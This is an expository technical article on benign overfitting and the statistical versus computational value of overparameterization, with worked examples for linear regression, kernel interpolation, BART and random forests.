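# Benign overfitting and the computational value of overparameterization in ensemble models

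## What do overparameterization and benign overfitting mean?

Overparameterization means giving a statistical or machine-learning model more parameters, or more parts, than it needs to describe its target or fit its training data. Random forests, boosted trees, wide neural networks and Bayesian tree ensembles are often overparameterized. Many of them also show benign overfitting, meaning that they fit noisy training data exactly and still predict new data well, which classical statistics gave little reason to expect.

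Researchers often also claim that overparameterization makes a model easier to fit, because a search algorithm then has more ways to reach a good solution. This claim is about computation, while the previous one is about prediction, but people regularly cite evidence for one in support of the other.

### Prediction from noisy examples

An estate agent has records of n flats, each with inputs x (size, age, distance from the station) and a label y (the price), and wants a rule that predicts the prices of other flats. We usually assume that y = f*(x) + ε, where f* is a true but unknown function and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². The training error is the average squared gap between the rule's predictions and the n recorded labels. The test error is the same average over new examples. Even f* has a test error of σ², called the irreducible error, because no rule can predict the noise.

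The rest of the error has two sources. Imagine collecting many training sets from the same market and fitting the rule afresh to each one. At a given input, the bias is the gap between the average of all these predictions and the truth, and the variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around their own average. The expected test error at that input is then

bias² + variance + σ².

A straight line fitted to a curved relationship has high bias, and a model that fits every random fluctuation in the labels has high variance. In the textbook account, bias falls and variance rises as the model grows, so test error follows a U-shaped curve and the analyst should choose a model size near the minimum. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, cites a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize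 poorly".

A rule with zero training error interpolates, meaning that its prediction equals the label at every training example, even when the label is noisy. Researchers disagree about whether to call this "overfitting", partly because they define the word differently. Curth argues that the word already implies bad prediction, which makes "benign overfitting" a contradiction, and prefers "benign interpolation". Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, use "overfitting" literally, to mean fitting the data more closely than one should expect to, regardless of how well the rule predicts new data.

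*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by their expected test error as the sample size n grows to infinity. Formally, overfitting is benign if that error approaches the irreducible level, tempered if it approaches a higher finite level, and catastrophic if it grows without bound or, in classification, ends up no better than guessing. Because these terms describe a limit, they don't strictly apply to a single fit to one data set, though such a fit can show where the difference between them comes from.

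### The models

A decision tree divides the inputs into regions with a sequence of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a flat is larger than 60 square metres. All inputs in the same final region, or leaf, get the same prediction.

Bagging fits many trees, each to a random resample of the training data, and averages their predictions. The trees make partly different errors, so averaging lowers the variance.

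A random forest adds randomness to bagging by letting the algorithm choose only among a random subset of the inputs at each split. This makes the trees less alike, so averaging them removes more variance. For classification, common software grows each tree until it fits its own resample perfectly.

Boosting builds trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to what the earlier ones left unexplained. AdaBoost, the original boosting algorithm, does this by raising the weight of every misclassified example before fitting the next tree. The final prediction is a weighted sum or vote of all the trees.

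A neural network with one hidden layer adds up the outputs of many units, called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus an offset, applies a fixed nonlinear function such as max(0, z), and multiplies the result by an output weight. Training usually uses gradient descent, which changes all the weights in small steps that lower the training error.

A mixture model describes a population as a blend of groups, each with its own distribution. For example, the heights of adults might be a blend of two bell curves. The parameters are then each curve's proportion, centre and width.

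Trees, neurons and bell curves are the components of these models. In a Bayesian version, the analyst also assigns probabilities to the possible parameter settings. The prior describes how plausible each setting is before the data arrive, and the posterior describes this afterwards. Most models have no formula for averages over the posterior, so analysts use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk over parameter settings that in the long run visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability. Averaging the predictions along the walk approximates the posterior's prediction. An accurate approximation can require a very long walk, because the walk can stay near one group of good settings for a long time before it reaches another.

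Bayesian additive regression trees, or BART, model the label as a sum of m small trees plus normally distributed noise (Chipman, George and McCulloch, 2008, *BART*). A prior keeps each tree's contribution small, and an MCMC sampler revises the trees one at a time. The paper's default is m = 200.

### Six points and two curves

As an example, suppose the inputs are x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the true function is f*(x) = 2 for every x. Noise adds or subtracts 1 at each input, giving the labels 3, 1, 1, 3, 1 and 3.

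Exactly one polynomial of degree five or less passes through all six points. A different curve through the same points comes from a weighted average of the labels, in which the label at xᵢ has weight

wᵢ(x) = |x − xᵢ|^(−0.49).

The weight of a point grows to infinity as x approaches it, so there the average equals that point's own label. Everywhere else the other five labels count too. Both curves have zero training error. Halfway between the points they look like this:

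| x | Truth | Polynomial | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.53 | 1.95 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.38 | 1.78 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 2.22 | 1.94 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 2.56 | 1.98 |
| 4.5 | 2 | −0.09 | 2.02 |

The polynomial's mean squared distance from the truth at these five places is 1.53, and the weighted average's is about 0.01. The gap is wider beyond the data, where the polynomial reaches 51 at x = 6. The weighted average has spikes instead. It equals 3 at x = 3, drops to 2.60 at x = 3.01 and 2.24 at x = 3.1, and is back near 2 by the midpoint. The example favours the weighted average because the truth is flat and the six noise terms happen to cancel, but the mechanism is general. A polynomial has to bend along its whole length to pass through one bad label, whereas the spiky curve keeps most of the error near that label.

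Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015) make the same point in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, using an example with a single bad observation. Ordinary least squares does not interpolate, and the bad observation tilts its entire fitted line. An interpolating curve that is sufficiently local departs from the truth only near that observation. Fitting noise exactly can therefore do less harm than not interpolating, provided the fit is local enough.

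Spikes do not help at the training inputs themselves. If the test used the same six inputs with fresh noise, every interpolating rule would have an expected error of exactly 2σ², as Curth shows. The old noise in the prediction would contribute σ², and the new noise in the label would contribute the other σ². Interpolating noisy labels can be harmless only because new inputs almost always fall between the old ones.

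The two curves also fall at opposite ends of the classification by Mallinar and colleagues. Polynomial interpolation is catastrophic in the limit, and averaging with a suitable weight that is infinite at distance zero is benign. Joining the points with straight lines falls in between, as tempered. In *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?* (2018), Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov ignore all points beyond a certain distance from x and shrink that distance at a set rate as the data grow. If the weight's exponent is below half the number of input dimensions, their average then approaches the truth as fast as any method can for functions of a given smoothness. Without the cut-off, the known benign case is an exponent exactly equal to the number of input dimensions, according to *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025).

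Spikes also matter in kernel methods, which predict with a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) proves for a broad class of these methods, with the number of input variables held fixed, that a fit whose training error is clearly below the noise level stays a fixed distance from the truth unless it is much spikier than the standard interpolating solution. Data with very many dimensions can behave differently, and *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all work on benign overfitting in neural networks concerns data with far more dimensions than examples.

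### Many parameters, exact fit, surplus components

"Overparameterized" can describe at least three different properties, and a model may have any of them without the others.

Overparameterization means having many parameters relative to the number of training examples. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) defines it as having enough parameters to satisfy all the constraints that an exact fit imposes. Such a model can usually interpolate the training data, but it need not, since an analyst may stop training early or penalize large weights. When it does interpolate, there are typically infinitely many exact fits, and how well the model predicts depends on which one the algorithm picks. For linear models, a theorem gives conditions under which the exact solution with the smallest norm predicts well. In several model families, test error falls a second time as parameters are added beyond the point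 of exact fit, a pattern called double descent.

Interpolation is separate from overparameterization and does not require many parameters, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to what a model can fit. The spiky average above interpolates with no trained parameters, as does the one-nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, recall the family of curves sin(αx), which has a single parameter, α. For arbitrarily large sets of suitably placed points, some value of α reproduces any given pattern of plus and minus labels.

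The remaining property is having more components than the truth needs. This can be defined only relative to a known or assumed truth, so researchers often construct the truth themselves. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) generate labels with a "teacher" network of M neurons, train a "student" network of N neurons to match them, and call N/M the overparameterization ratio. A student with eight neurons and a teacher with four give a ratio of 2, so the student has twice the neurons it needs. But with two inputs it has only 33 parameters, which is very few for the large data sets they train it on.

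A BART model can have surplus trees without interpolating its training data. Under the default prior, a tree has about 2.5 leaves on average, so a model with 2,000 trees has about 5,000 leaf values. If it were fitted to 1,000 flats whose prices depend on three inputs, each through its own simple step function, it would have far more trees than it needs and more parameters than examples, but it would not have to fit the 1,000 prices exactly. The model includes a noise term for what the trees leave unexplained, and the prior on each leaf value tightens as trees are added. Once the labels have been rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5, each leaf value in a model with m trees has a prior standard deviation of 0.25/√m, which is 0.018 for 200 trees and 0.0056 for 2,000. The prior standard deviation of the whole sum remains 0.25, so adding trees makes each tree's contribution smaller. Chipman and colleagues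 point out that many different sets of trees then add up to an identical function. Good predictions from a 2,000-tree BART model are therefore not evidence that interpolation is harmless, because the model may not be interpolating.

### Two questions about the surplus

Whether surplus parameters harm prediction is a separate question from whether they make computation easier. Surplus parameters have statistical value if the fitted model predicts better because of them. They have computational value if they help an algorithm find a good fit or sample a posterior in fewer steps or with a better chance of success. Bartlett and colleagues treat the two questions separately for deep learning. They conjecture that overparameterization makes training tractable, and they offer another conjecture to explain why the resulting exact fits predict well.

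A yes to the computational question doesn't answer the statistical one. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount an experiment in which Zhang and co-workers replaced the labels of a standard image collection with random ones. Large networks still easily reached near-zero training error, but their test error was high because there was no relationship between images and labels to learn.

The inference fails in the other direction too. The spiky average interpolates and predicts well, but it is computed from a formula, so there is no search for extra components to speed up. Even when there is a search, extra components can improve prediction without making the search easier. In teacher-student networks with noisy labels, according to *Neural networks* (2023), extra student neurons can lower the test error simply by averaging out noise if the network learns its output weights. If the output weights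 are fixed, the extra neurons contribute only noise and prediction gets worse.

*On the Computational Efficiency of Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (Tan, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) proves that adding trees can also improve computation while leaving the statistical target essentially the same. The proof applies to a slightly modified BART sampler when the true regression function is additive.

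The two kinds of value are hard to tell apart from test error alone. Chipman and colleagues report that BART's predictions improve dramatically as the number of trees rises from one, then level off, and eventually get very slightly worse. The early improvement could occur because a sum of many trees describes the truth better than one tree does, because the sampler, with more trees to adjust, comes closer to a posterior that a smaller model's sampler fails to explore, or both. Separating these explanations requires measuring the search itself, such as the share of training runs that reach the best possible fit, as Sandbrink and colleagues do, or the number of steps a random walk needs to first reach the settings with high posterior probability.

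## When can a linear model fit the noise and still predict well?

Linear regression is the simplest model that can fit noisy labels exactly, and the one for which mathematicians have come closest to fully explaining when doing so is harmless. It predicts a label with a weighted sum of p features, xᵀθ = x₁θ₁ + … + x_pθ_p, where x lists the features of one example and θ lists the coefficients. Suppose each true label is also such a sum plus noise, y = xᵀθ* + ε, where θ* lists the true coefficients and the noise ε has variance σ². The model is overparameterized when p is greater than n, the number of training examples.

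### The shortest exact fit

The n training inputs form the rows of a matrix X, and the labels form a vector y. A coefficient vector θ that fits the data exactly satisfies Xθ = y, which is n equations in p unknowns. When p exceeds n, there are typically infinitely many solutions, and the minimum-norm interpolator is the one with the smallest Euclidean length ‖θ‖.

To find it, split any θ into two perpendicular parts: a combination of the training inputs, Xᵀa, and a remainder v that is perpendicular to all of them. The remainder has no effect on the training predictions, because Xv = 0. An exact fit therefore needs XXᵀa = y, whatever v is. Since ‖θ‖² = ‖Xᵀa‖² + ‖v‖², the length is smallest when v = 0, and so

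θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

For example, if the only training point has features (1, 2) and label 5, the coefficients (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit it exactly. Their squared lengths are 25, 10 and 5. Of all exact fits, (1, 2) is the shortest because it is a multiple of the input.

Gradient descent finds this solution without an explicit penalty on the length of θ. On the squared error, each step replaces θ with θ + tXᵀ(y − Xθ), where t is the step size. Every step adds a combination of the training inputs, so a run that starts at zero never gains a part perpendicular to them. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that the run then converges to θ̂ if t is small enough. In the example, gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 2). From (2, −1) it would end at (3, 1), because (2, −1) is perpendicular to the input and no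 step changes it.

Researchers call this implicit regularization because the preference for short solutions comes from the algorithm and its starting point. Explicit regularization adds a penalty to the loss. Ridge regression, for instance, minimizes ‖Xθ − y‖² + λ‖θ‖², and its solution approaches θ̂ as λ shrinks to zero.

### The peak at p = n

The easiest case to calculate has isotropic Gaussian features, meaning that all p features are independent and standard normal. The excess error, which is the test error minus the irreducible σ², then equals ‖θ̂ − θ*‖². Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derive its expected value exactly for any n and p. When the model includes every relevant feature, it is

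σ²p/(n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2,

σ²n/(p − n − 1) + ‖θ*‖²(1 − n/p) for p ≥ n + 2.

For the three values of p in between, it is infinite. The σ² terms are variance, and the ‖θ*‖² term is bias. With n = 100 the formulas give:

| p | Variance | Share of signal lost to bias | Excess error if ‖θ*‖² = 5σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10σ² | 0% | 10σ² |
| 110 | 11.1σ² | 9% | 11.6σ² |
| 1,000 | 0.11σ² | 90% | 4.6σ² |

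The variance peaks because the labels become hard to fit separately. Above the threshold, the noise adds Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε to the coefficients, and the expected squared length of this vector is σ² times the sum of the diagonal entries of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. The i-th entry equals 1/dᵢ², where dᵢ is the distance from the i-th input to the space spanned by the other n − 1 inputs. To fit the noise in one label without changing the other fits, the coefficients have to move along the part of its input that is orthogonal to the other inputs. The smaller that part is, the farther they have to move.

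With p = 100, the other 99 inputs leave only one free dimension, so dᵢ is often close to zero. With p = 1,000, they leave 901 free dimensions. The expected value of 1/dᵢ² is then 1/899, so the expected sum over all 100 inputs is about 0.11.

But the interpolator still predicts poorly at p = 1,000. The estimate can contain only the part of θ* that lies in the span of the 100 inputs, and a random 100-dimensional subspace of a 1,000-dimensional space captures on average a tenth of the squared length. Bartlett (2022) calls the result "a low variance estimate of 0" in *Benign Overfitting in Linear and Nonlinear Settings*. The excess error in the last column of the table is 4.6σ², only slightly below the 5σ² from predicting zero for every input. Hastie and colleagues also show that for isotropic features, in the limit of large n and p, ridge regression with a well-tuned penalty has lower error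 than the interpolator at every ratio of p to n.

Variance falls beyond the peak, so test error descends a second time. Researchers have also reported this pattern, called double descent, for neural networks and random forests. The second descent can go lower than the first if the smaller models lack relevant features. In an example from Belkin and colleagues, 100 features matter equally on average, and the analyst fits a model to 40 training examples using p features chosen at random. With ‖θ*‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04, their formula gives a test error of 1.04 with no features, 3.2 with 30, infinity around 40, 1.6 with 60 and 0.67 with all 100, so the largest model is the best. If the analyst instead knows which features matter most and adds them in that order, the best model in their example has no more features than training examples.

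### The theorem

Isotropic features are a bad setting for benign overfitting because every direction matters equally to the prediction, so there is no direction in which the model can fit the noise with little effect on test error. Real features are usually correlated, so the data vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the principal directions. An error of size e in the coefficient along direction i adds λᵢe² to the test error, so an error along a low-variance direction adds little.

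Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, turn this into a nearly complete characterization. Let S_k = λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + … be the total variance outside the k leading directions. They define two effective ranks,

r_k = S_k / λ_{k+1}  and  R_k = S_k² / (λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …).

Both ranks equal m if the remaining variance is spread equally over m directions, and they are close to 1 if nearly all of it lies in one direction.

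The theorem assumes that the truth is linear, that the noise has light tails, and that the data become independent, light-tailed variables once one rotates them to the principal directions and rescales them. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn, where b is a constant. If k* is more than a certain fraction of n, the expected excess error is at least a constant times σ². Otherwise, for normal noise, the excess error is with probability at least 1 − δ at most

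c λ₁‖θ*‖² max{√(r₀/n), r₀/n, √(ln(1/δ)/n)} + c ln(1/δ) σ² (k*/n + n/R_{k*}),

and its expected value is at least (σ²/c)(k*/n + n/R_{k*}). The constants b and c depend only on how light the tails of the data are.

The first term bounds the loss of signal. It is small only if r₀, the total variance of the data divided by the variance λ₁ in the strongest direction, is small compared with n. The 1,000 isotropic features don't meet this condition, since r₀/n = 10.

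The k*/n term is the usual error from estimating k* coefficients from n noisy labels. Ordinary least squares on k* features also has a variance of about σ²k*/n.

The n/R_{k*} term accounts for the error added by interpolating the noise in n labels, and R_{k*} measures how many weak directions the fit spreads that noise across. For the isotropic features with p = 1,000, k* is zero if b is at most 10, and n/R₀ is 0.1, close to the exact variance of 0.11σ².

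R_k cannot exceed the number of remaining directions, so the bound is small only if there are far more features than examples. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that overparameterization is essential for benign overfitting in this setting. It isn't sufficient, because the weak directions must also have similar variances or be so numerous that differences in their variances matter less.

These requirements conflict, because the noise term is small when many directions have similar variance, while the signal term is small when the variances have a small sum. If the covariance is fixed and infinite-dimensional, very few rates of decay in the variances meet both requirements. For variances of the form k^(−α) (ln(k+1))^(−β), overfitting is benign only when α = 1 and β > 1, where the sum is only just finite.

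Many more patterns of variance allow benign overfitting if the dimension is finite and grows with n. For example, the variance in direction k can be k^(−1/2) for the first p directions and zero after that, as long as p grows faster than n and slower than n². Rapidly decaying variances also allow it if the data contain a little independent noise in each of p ≫ n directions. The total variance of that noise must be small compared with n, but not exponentially small.

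### A worked case

Take n = 100, with five directions of variance 1 and 10,000 directions of variance 0.001. The total variance of the weak directions is S₅ = 10, so

r₅ = 10/0.001 = 10,000  and  R₅ = 10²/(10,000 × 0.001²) = 10,000.

The earlier ranks, r₀ to r₄, are all 15 or less. Hence k* = 5 if b lies between 0.15 and 100, and the noise term is about

σ²(5/100 + 100/10,000) = 0.06σ²,

up to constants. The model has 10,005 coefficients and fits all 100 labels exactly, but the noise adds only about 6% to the irreducible error.

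The matrix XXᵀ is the sum of a part from the strong features and a part from the weak features. Each diagonal entry of the weak part is a sum of 10,000 squares that average 0.001, so it is about 10. The off-diagonal entries average zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The eigenvalues of the weak part then lie between about 8 and 12, so it is close to 10 times the identity matrix. Ridge regression on the strong features alone would add λ times the identity to the strong part. The five strong coefficients are therefore almost the same as this ridge regression would give with λ = 10.

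Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign Overfitting in Ridge Regression*, prove this in general. In their bounds, an explicit penalty λ adds to the variance of the tail, so λ + S_k replaces S_k throughout. They also sharpen the signal term. Signal along the weak directions is lost, and the squared loss along the strong ones is proportional to (S_k/n)². In the worked case, the implicit penalty multiplies the strong coefficients by about 100/(100 + 10), a shrinkage of about 9%, which loses less than 1% of the squared signal. Treating the weak part as exactly 10 times the identity gives a variance of about 0.041σ² from the strong directions and 0.010σ² from the weak ones, so the bound's unknown constants matter little here.

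The weak features also have to fit the residual left by the strong ones, which is roughly σ at each training example. Their coefficient vector is the sum of the training inputs' weak parts, each multiplied by that example's residual and divided by 10. The dot product of a training input's weak part with itself is about 10, which restores the full residual. For a new input, the dot product with each training input's weak part is only about 0.1 in size, with a random sign. The contributions from the 100 training examples add up to about √100 × 0.1 × σ/10 = 0.1σ, and squaring this gives the 0.01σ² in the noise term.

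These are the spikes of the weighted average from the earlier example, in 10,000 dimensions. Bartlett describes both methods as a simple component that predicts plus a spiky component that fits the noise.

If the signal is strong, an implicit penalty of 10 shrinks the coefficients too much, and Tsigler and Bartlett show that a negative explicit penalty can then help. Setting λ = −5 reduces the total penalty to 5 and the shrinkage to about 5%, but it raises the noise term for the weak directions from 0.01σ² to 100 × 0.01/5² = 0.04σ².

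All of this assumes the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. According to Barzilai and Shamir's *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026), Adam, a standard optimizer for neural networks, in some settings favours the exact fit whose largest coefficient is smallest. With features (1, 2) and label 5, that fit has coefficients (5/3, 5/3), while the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm has coefficients (1, 2). Their sufficient condition for the Euclidean norm is, roughly, that n is far larger than the total variance of the weak features and far smaller than their number, and the worked case meets it (10 ≪ 100 ≪ 10,000). For the largest-coefficient norm, n must be far larger than the variance of one weak feature times the square of the number of weak features. In the worked case that product is 100,000 and n is only 100, so the guarantee no longer applies, although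 the data are the same.

Barzilai and Shamir also prove that when the features are scaled random signs, the fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients can have excess error that grows like σ² ln n. Earlier proofs of benign overfitting for this norm assumed Gaussian features, and this result shows that they depended on that assumption.

### What happens as the data grow

If the analyst in the worked case collects 1,000 examples and the 10,005 feature variances stay fixed, the noise term rises to σ²(5/1,000 + 1,000/10,000) = 0.105σ². The variance peaks near 10,005 examples, and beyond that the model can no longer fit noisy labels exactly. More data can therefore make an interpolating model worse, and overfitting stays benign only if the number of weak features keeps growing as the sample grows.

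The labels benign, tempered and catastrophic describe such limits. Mallinar and colleagues apply them to kernel regression, which is equivalent to linear regression on a fixed and usually infinite list of features. With no ridge penalty, the outcome depends on how fast the variances of the features decay (in each row a is any number above 1):

| Variance of the i-th feature | Limit of the test error | Type |
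|---|---|---|
| i⁻¹(ln i)^(−a) | σ² | Benign |
| i^(−a) | aσ² | Tempered |
| i^(−ln i), or faster decay | Infinite | Catastrophic |

A fixed positive ridge penalty makes all of them benign, although the model then no longer interpolates.

The table follows from a formula in which the test error for large n is about σ² · n/(n − L₁² − L₂² − …), where Lᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the i-th coefficient that the fit picks up from the data. For an interpolating fit, these shares add up to n. If the variances fall steeply, about n features have shares close to 1, so the squared shares also add up to almost n and the error becomes very large. If the variances fall slowly, the shares are small and spread over many more than n features, so their squares add up to much less than n. If the variances follow the power law i^(−a), the squared shares add up to n(1 − 1/a), so the test error is about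 aσ².

The variances for the Laplace kernel, whose bumps have a sharp point, follow a power law with a = 1 + 1/d, where d is the number of input variables. The formula therefore predicts an excess error of σ²/d, which shrinks as d grows. The variances for the smooth Gaussian kernel fall faster than any power law, so that kernel overfits catastrophically without a ridge penalty. Experiments by Mallinar and colleagues show the predicted pattern for both kernels.

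The formula is more reliable for the type of overfitting than for the exact error. It comes from non-rigorous methods in statistical physics and treats the features as Gaussian. With one input, the Laplace kernel's fit approaches straight lines between neighbouring points as the data grow. At a random place between two points, such a line has an average excess error of two thirds of σ², whereas the formula gives σ², though both values count as tempered overfitting.

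### Smooth interpolation with few inputs

Haas and colleagues showed that, when the number of input variables is fixed, interpolating kernel fits must be very spiky to be benign. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* proves a similar result for a large class of functions, most of which no kernel method produces. A Sobolev norm measures a function's roughness by adding up the sizes of its derivatives up to order s, where a derivative's size is the q-th root of the integral of its absolute value to the power q. The theorem covers every exact fit whose norm is within a fixed factor γ of the smallest possible. With high probability, once the number of training points n is large enough, the excess error of all these fits stays above a constant that does not depend on n.

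The result holds only if the order s lies between d/q and 1.5d/q. With three inputs (d = 3) and q = 2, for example, it applies to s = 2. The inputs must also fill a bounded region, with a density that is neither close to zero nor very large anywhere in it. The labels must be noisy throughout the region, and the best possible predictor must have a finite norm.

The proof depends on the width of the spikes. The typical gap between neighbouring training points is about n^(−1/d). Placing a bump about that wide on every point interpolates the data, so the smallest possible norm of an interpolating function is at most the norm of this one. At most of the noisy points, a function with a norm this small cannot have spikes much narrower than the gap. It is therefore wrong in a ball of volume about 1/n around each of those points. A fixed fraction of the n points have such a ball, so the total volume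 of the balls does not shrink as n grows.

The lower bound weakens quickly for rougher functions. With d = 3, q = 2 and s = 2, it is proportional to 1/γ⁶, so doubling the allowed norm divides it by 64. The theorem does not cover interpolators whose spikes keep narrowing relative to the gaps, so it does not conflict with the benign weighted averages. It does not conflict with Bartlett and colleagues' theorem either, because benign overfitting there usually relies on a dimension that grows faster than n.

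### When someone can choose the test input

Spikes are harmless only when test inputs rarely land on them. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, study an adversary who can move each test input by up to a distance r before the model predicts. They measure the squared gap between the prediction at the moved input and the true function's value at the original input. Their inputs lie in a d-dimensional unit cube with a density bounded above and below, the noise is normal, and the true function has a known degree of smoothness β.

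Without an adversary, interpolation need not cost anything, as the benign weighted averages show, and the best worst-case error over such functions is of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)). With an adversary, the best error for methods of any kind is of order

r^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

Peng and Yang prove that interpolating methods cannot avoid a further term, which is the expected value of the largest squared noise among the training points within distance r of x, averaged over x. This term arises because the adversary can move the input onto the noisiest training point within that distance, where an interpolating model outputs the noisy label.

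For example, suppose a single input is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with β = 1 and r = 0.01. With 100 examples, a typical input has about two training points within distance r, and the extra term is about 1.5σ². With 10,000 examples, it has about 200, and the extra term grows to about 9σ², even though both terms of the ordinary rate are then below 0.01. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. The result concerns the worst case, but it holds for every interpolating method. Models with large enough training errors avoid this problem.

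The benign linear model is fragile in the same way. In the worked case, the coefficients on the weak features have a squared length of about nσ²/S₅ = 10σ². A distance of 1 is about a quarter of a typical input's length, and moving a test input that far along this coefficient vector changes the prediction by about 3.2σ. The square of that change, 10σ², is more than 150 times the noise term of 0.06σ². Since benign overfitting requires S_k to be small compared with n, this sensitivity increases as the ordinary error improves. Peng and Yang cite a theorem of Hao and Zhang (2024) showing that the adversarial error of the minimum-norm interpolator can diverge while its ordinary error vanishes.

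### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues bounds the prediction error of θ̂ and does not address how long it takes to find θ̂. In linear regression this is a separate calculation. The speed of gradient descent depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of XXᵀ, which standard approximations for random matrices supply. The table shows roughly how many steps it takes, with the largest step size allowed in the proof of Hastie and colleagues, to cut the slowest part of the training error by a factor of 1,000 when n = 100:

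| Features | Steps | Share of signal lost |
|---|---|---|
| 110 isotropic | 12,000 | 9% |
| 1,000 isotropic | 22 | 90% |
| 5 strong and 10,000 weak | 130 | under 1%, if the signal is in the strong features |

Going from 110 to 1,000 isotropic features makes the search about 550 times faster, so extra features can have computational value even in this simple model. But the fastest of the three searches produces the estimate that loses the most signal.

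Linear regression is also unusually easy to optimize. Its squared error has no spurious local optima, so gradient descent with a suitable step size cannot get stuck at a poor fit. Algorithms that build tree ensembles have to choose splits one at a time, and they have no such guarantee.

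## Why can a random forest fit every training point and still predict well?

A regression tree algorithm picks the input and threshold that most reduce the squared error when each side of the split predicts its own mean. It then splits each side in the same way and never revises an earlier split. Without a stopping rule, it continues until every leaf contains a single training point. The tree then returns each training point's own label, so it interpolates the training data.

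A single tree that fits every training point predicts badly. Where the true function is flat, the tree's prediction at a new input is the true value plus the noise in one training label, so its variance is σ² no matter how much data there is. A random forest averages hundreds of such trees and often predicts very well, even though it has far more components than are needed to represent the true function.

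### What averaging removes

Suppose that the predictions of B trees at some input each have variance s², and that any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is 1/B² times the sum of B variances, each s², and B(B − 1) covariances, each ρs². This simplifies to

ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/B.

With s² = σ², the formula gives:

| Correlation | 1 tree | 10 trees | 100 trees | 1,000 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
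| ρ = 0.2 | 1.00σ² | 0.28σ² | 0.208σ² | 0.201σ² |
| ρ = 0.05 | 1.00σ² | 0.145σ² | 0.060σ² | 0.051σ² |

Adding trees shrinks only the second term. The algorithm grows each tree separately, without correcting the mistakes of the others, so adding trees doesn't make the forest fit the labels more closely. As B grows, the prediction approaches the average over all the trees that the random procedure could grow from the same training set. A larger B does not cause overfitting because the bias stays the same while the variance falls.

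The first term, ρs², is the variance of that limiting average across training sets. Adding more trees cannot reduce it, because they all come from the same data. The only way to reduce it is to make the trees less alike, which is why random forests restrict the inputs at each split.

In this setting, extra trees improve the average of the trees' predictions, which is a statistical benefit, but they have no computational value because they do not make any individual tree easier to find, and computing time grows in proportion to the number of trees, B.

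If the true function is constant and the splits ignore the labels, the correlation ρ is the probability that two random trees use the same training point. This is because each tree predicts with the label of one training point, so two trees make the same error if they use the same point and independent errors otherwise. If 20 training points each share a leaf with the new input in 5% of the trees, ρ is 20 × 0.05² = 0.05. If one point does so in half of the trees and ten others in 5% each, ρ is 0.5² + 10 × 0.05² = 0.275.

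At a training input, every tree uses that input's own label, so ρ = 1 and averaging removes none of the noise. Farther away, the trees draw on different points and the noise averages out. The forest's prediction therefore has a spike at each noisy label, like the weighted average in the six-point example.

If split thresholds lie midway between neighbouring training points, fully grown trees can have different leaves only when there are at least two input variables. With one variable, every tree ends up with the same leaves, whatever the order of its splits, and the forest is the one-nearest-neighbour rule. With more variables, one tree can separate two points by size and another by age, so their leaves have different shapes.

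### How far a noisy label reaches

Wyner and colleagues argue that random forests and AdaBoost both work because they average interpolating classifiers, which limits the effect of each noisy label to a small neighbourhood. They illustrate this with 20 points in a square divided into a 20-by-20 grid, with one point in each row and column. Fifteen points are labelled +1 and five are labelled −1. The true probability of +1 is 75% everywhere, so the best rule always predicts +1. A classifier that predicts −1 only in the five cells with a −1 label fits all the data and departs from the best rule on 5/400, or 1.25%, of the square. A classifier that uses only the horizontal input must predict −1 in the full column of each of those five points to fit the data, so it departs from the best rule on 25% of the square.

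In d dimensions, the smaller of these errors is 0.25/n^(d−1), which approaches zero as the amount of data grows when d is at least 2. The full columns still cover 25%. Both rules have zero training error, but the one that uses fewer inputs predicts far worse.

A single tree tends to surround a noisy point with a long thin strip. Different trees draw different strips, so a majority vote keeps the wrong label only where strips from most of the trees overlap. Simulations by Wyner and colleagues show how much this helps. In the first two rows of the table, a random 20% of the training labels are −1, and the best rule always predicts +1. In the third row, the more likely label depends on whether a point lies inside a circle, and 10% of labels are noise.

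| Simulation | Nearest neighbour | AdaBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, 400 points: departure from the best rule | 21% | 13% | 6% |
| 20 inputs, 5,000 points: departure from the best rule | about 20% expected | 0.08% | 0.01% |
| Circle, 1,000 points: test error (best possible 10%) | 20% | 13% | 13% |

The first two rows favor any method that tends to predict the majority label, and a heavily pruned tree would match the best rule there. The circle is a fairer test, and a pruned tree had an error of 18% on it because it had too few splits to follow the boundary.

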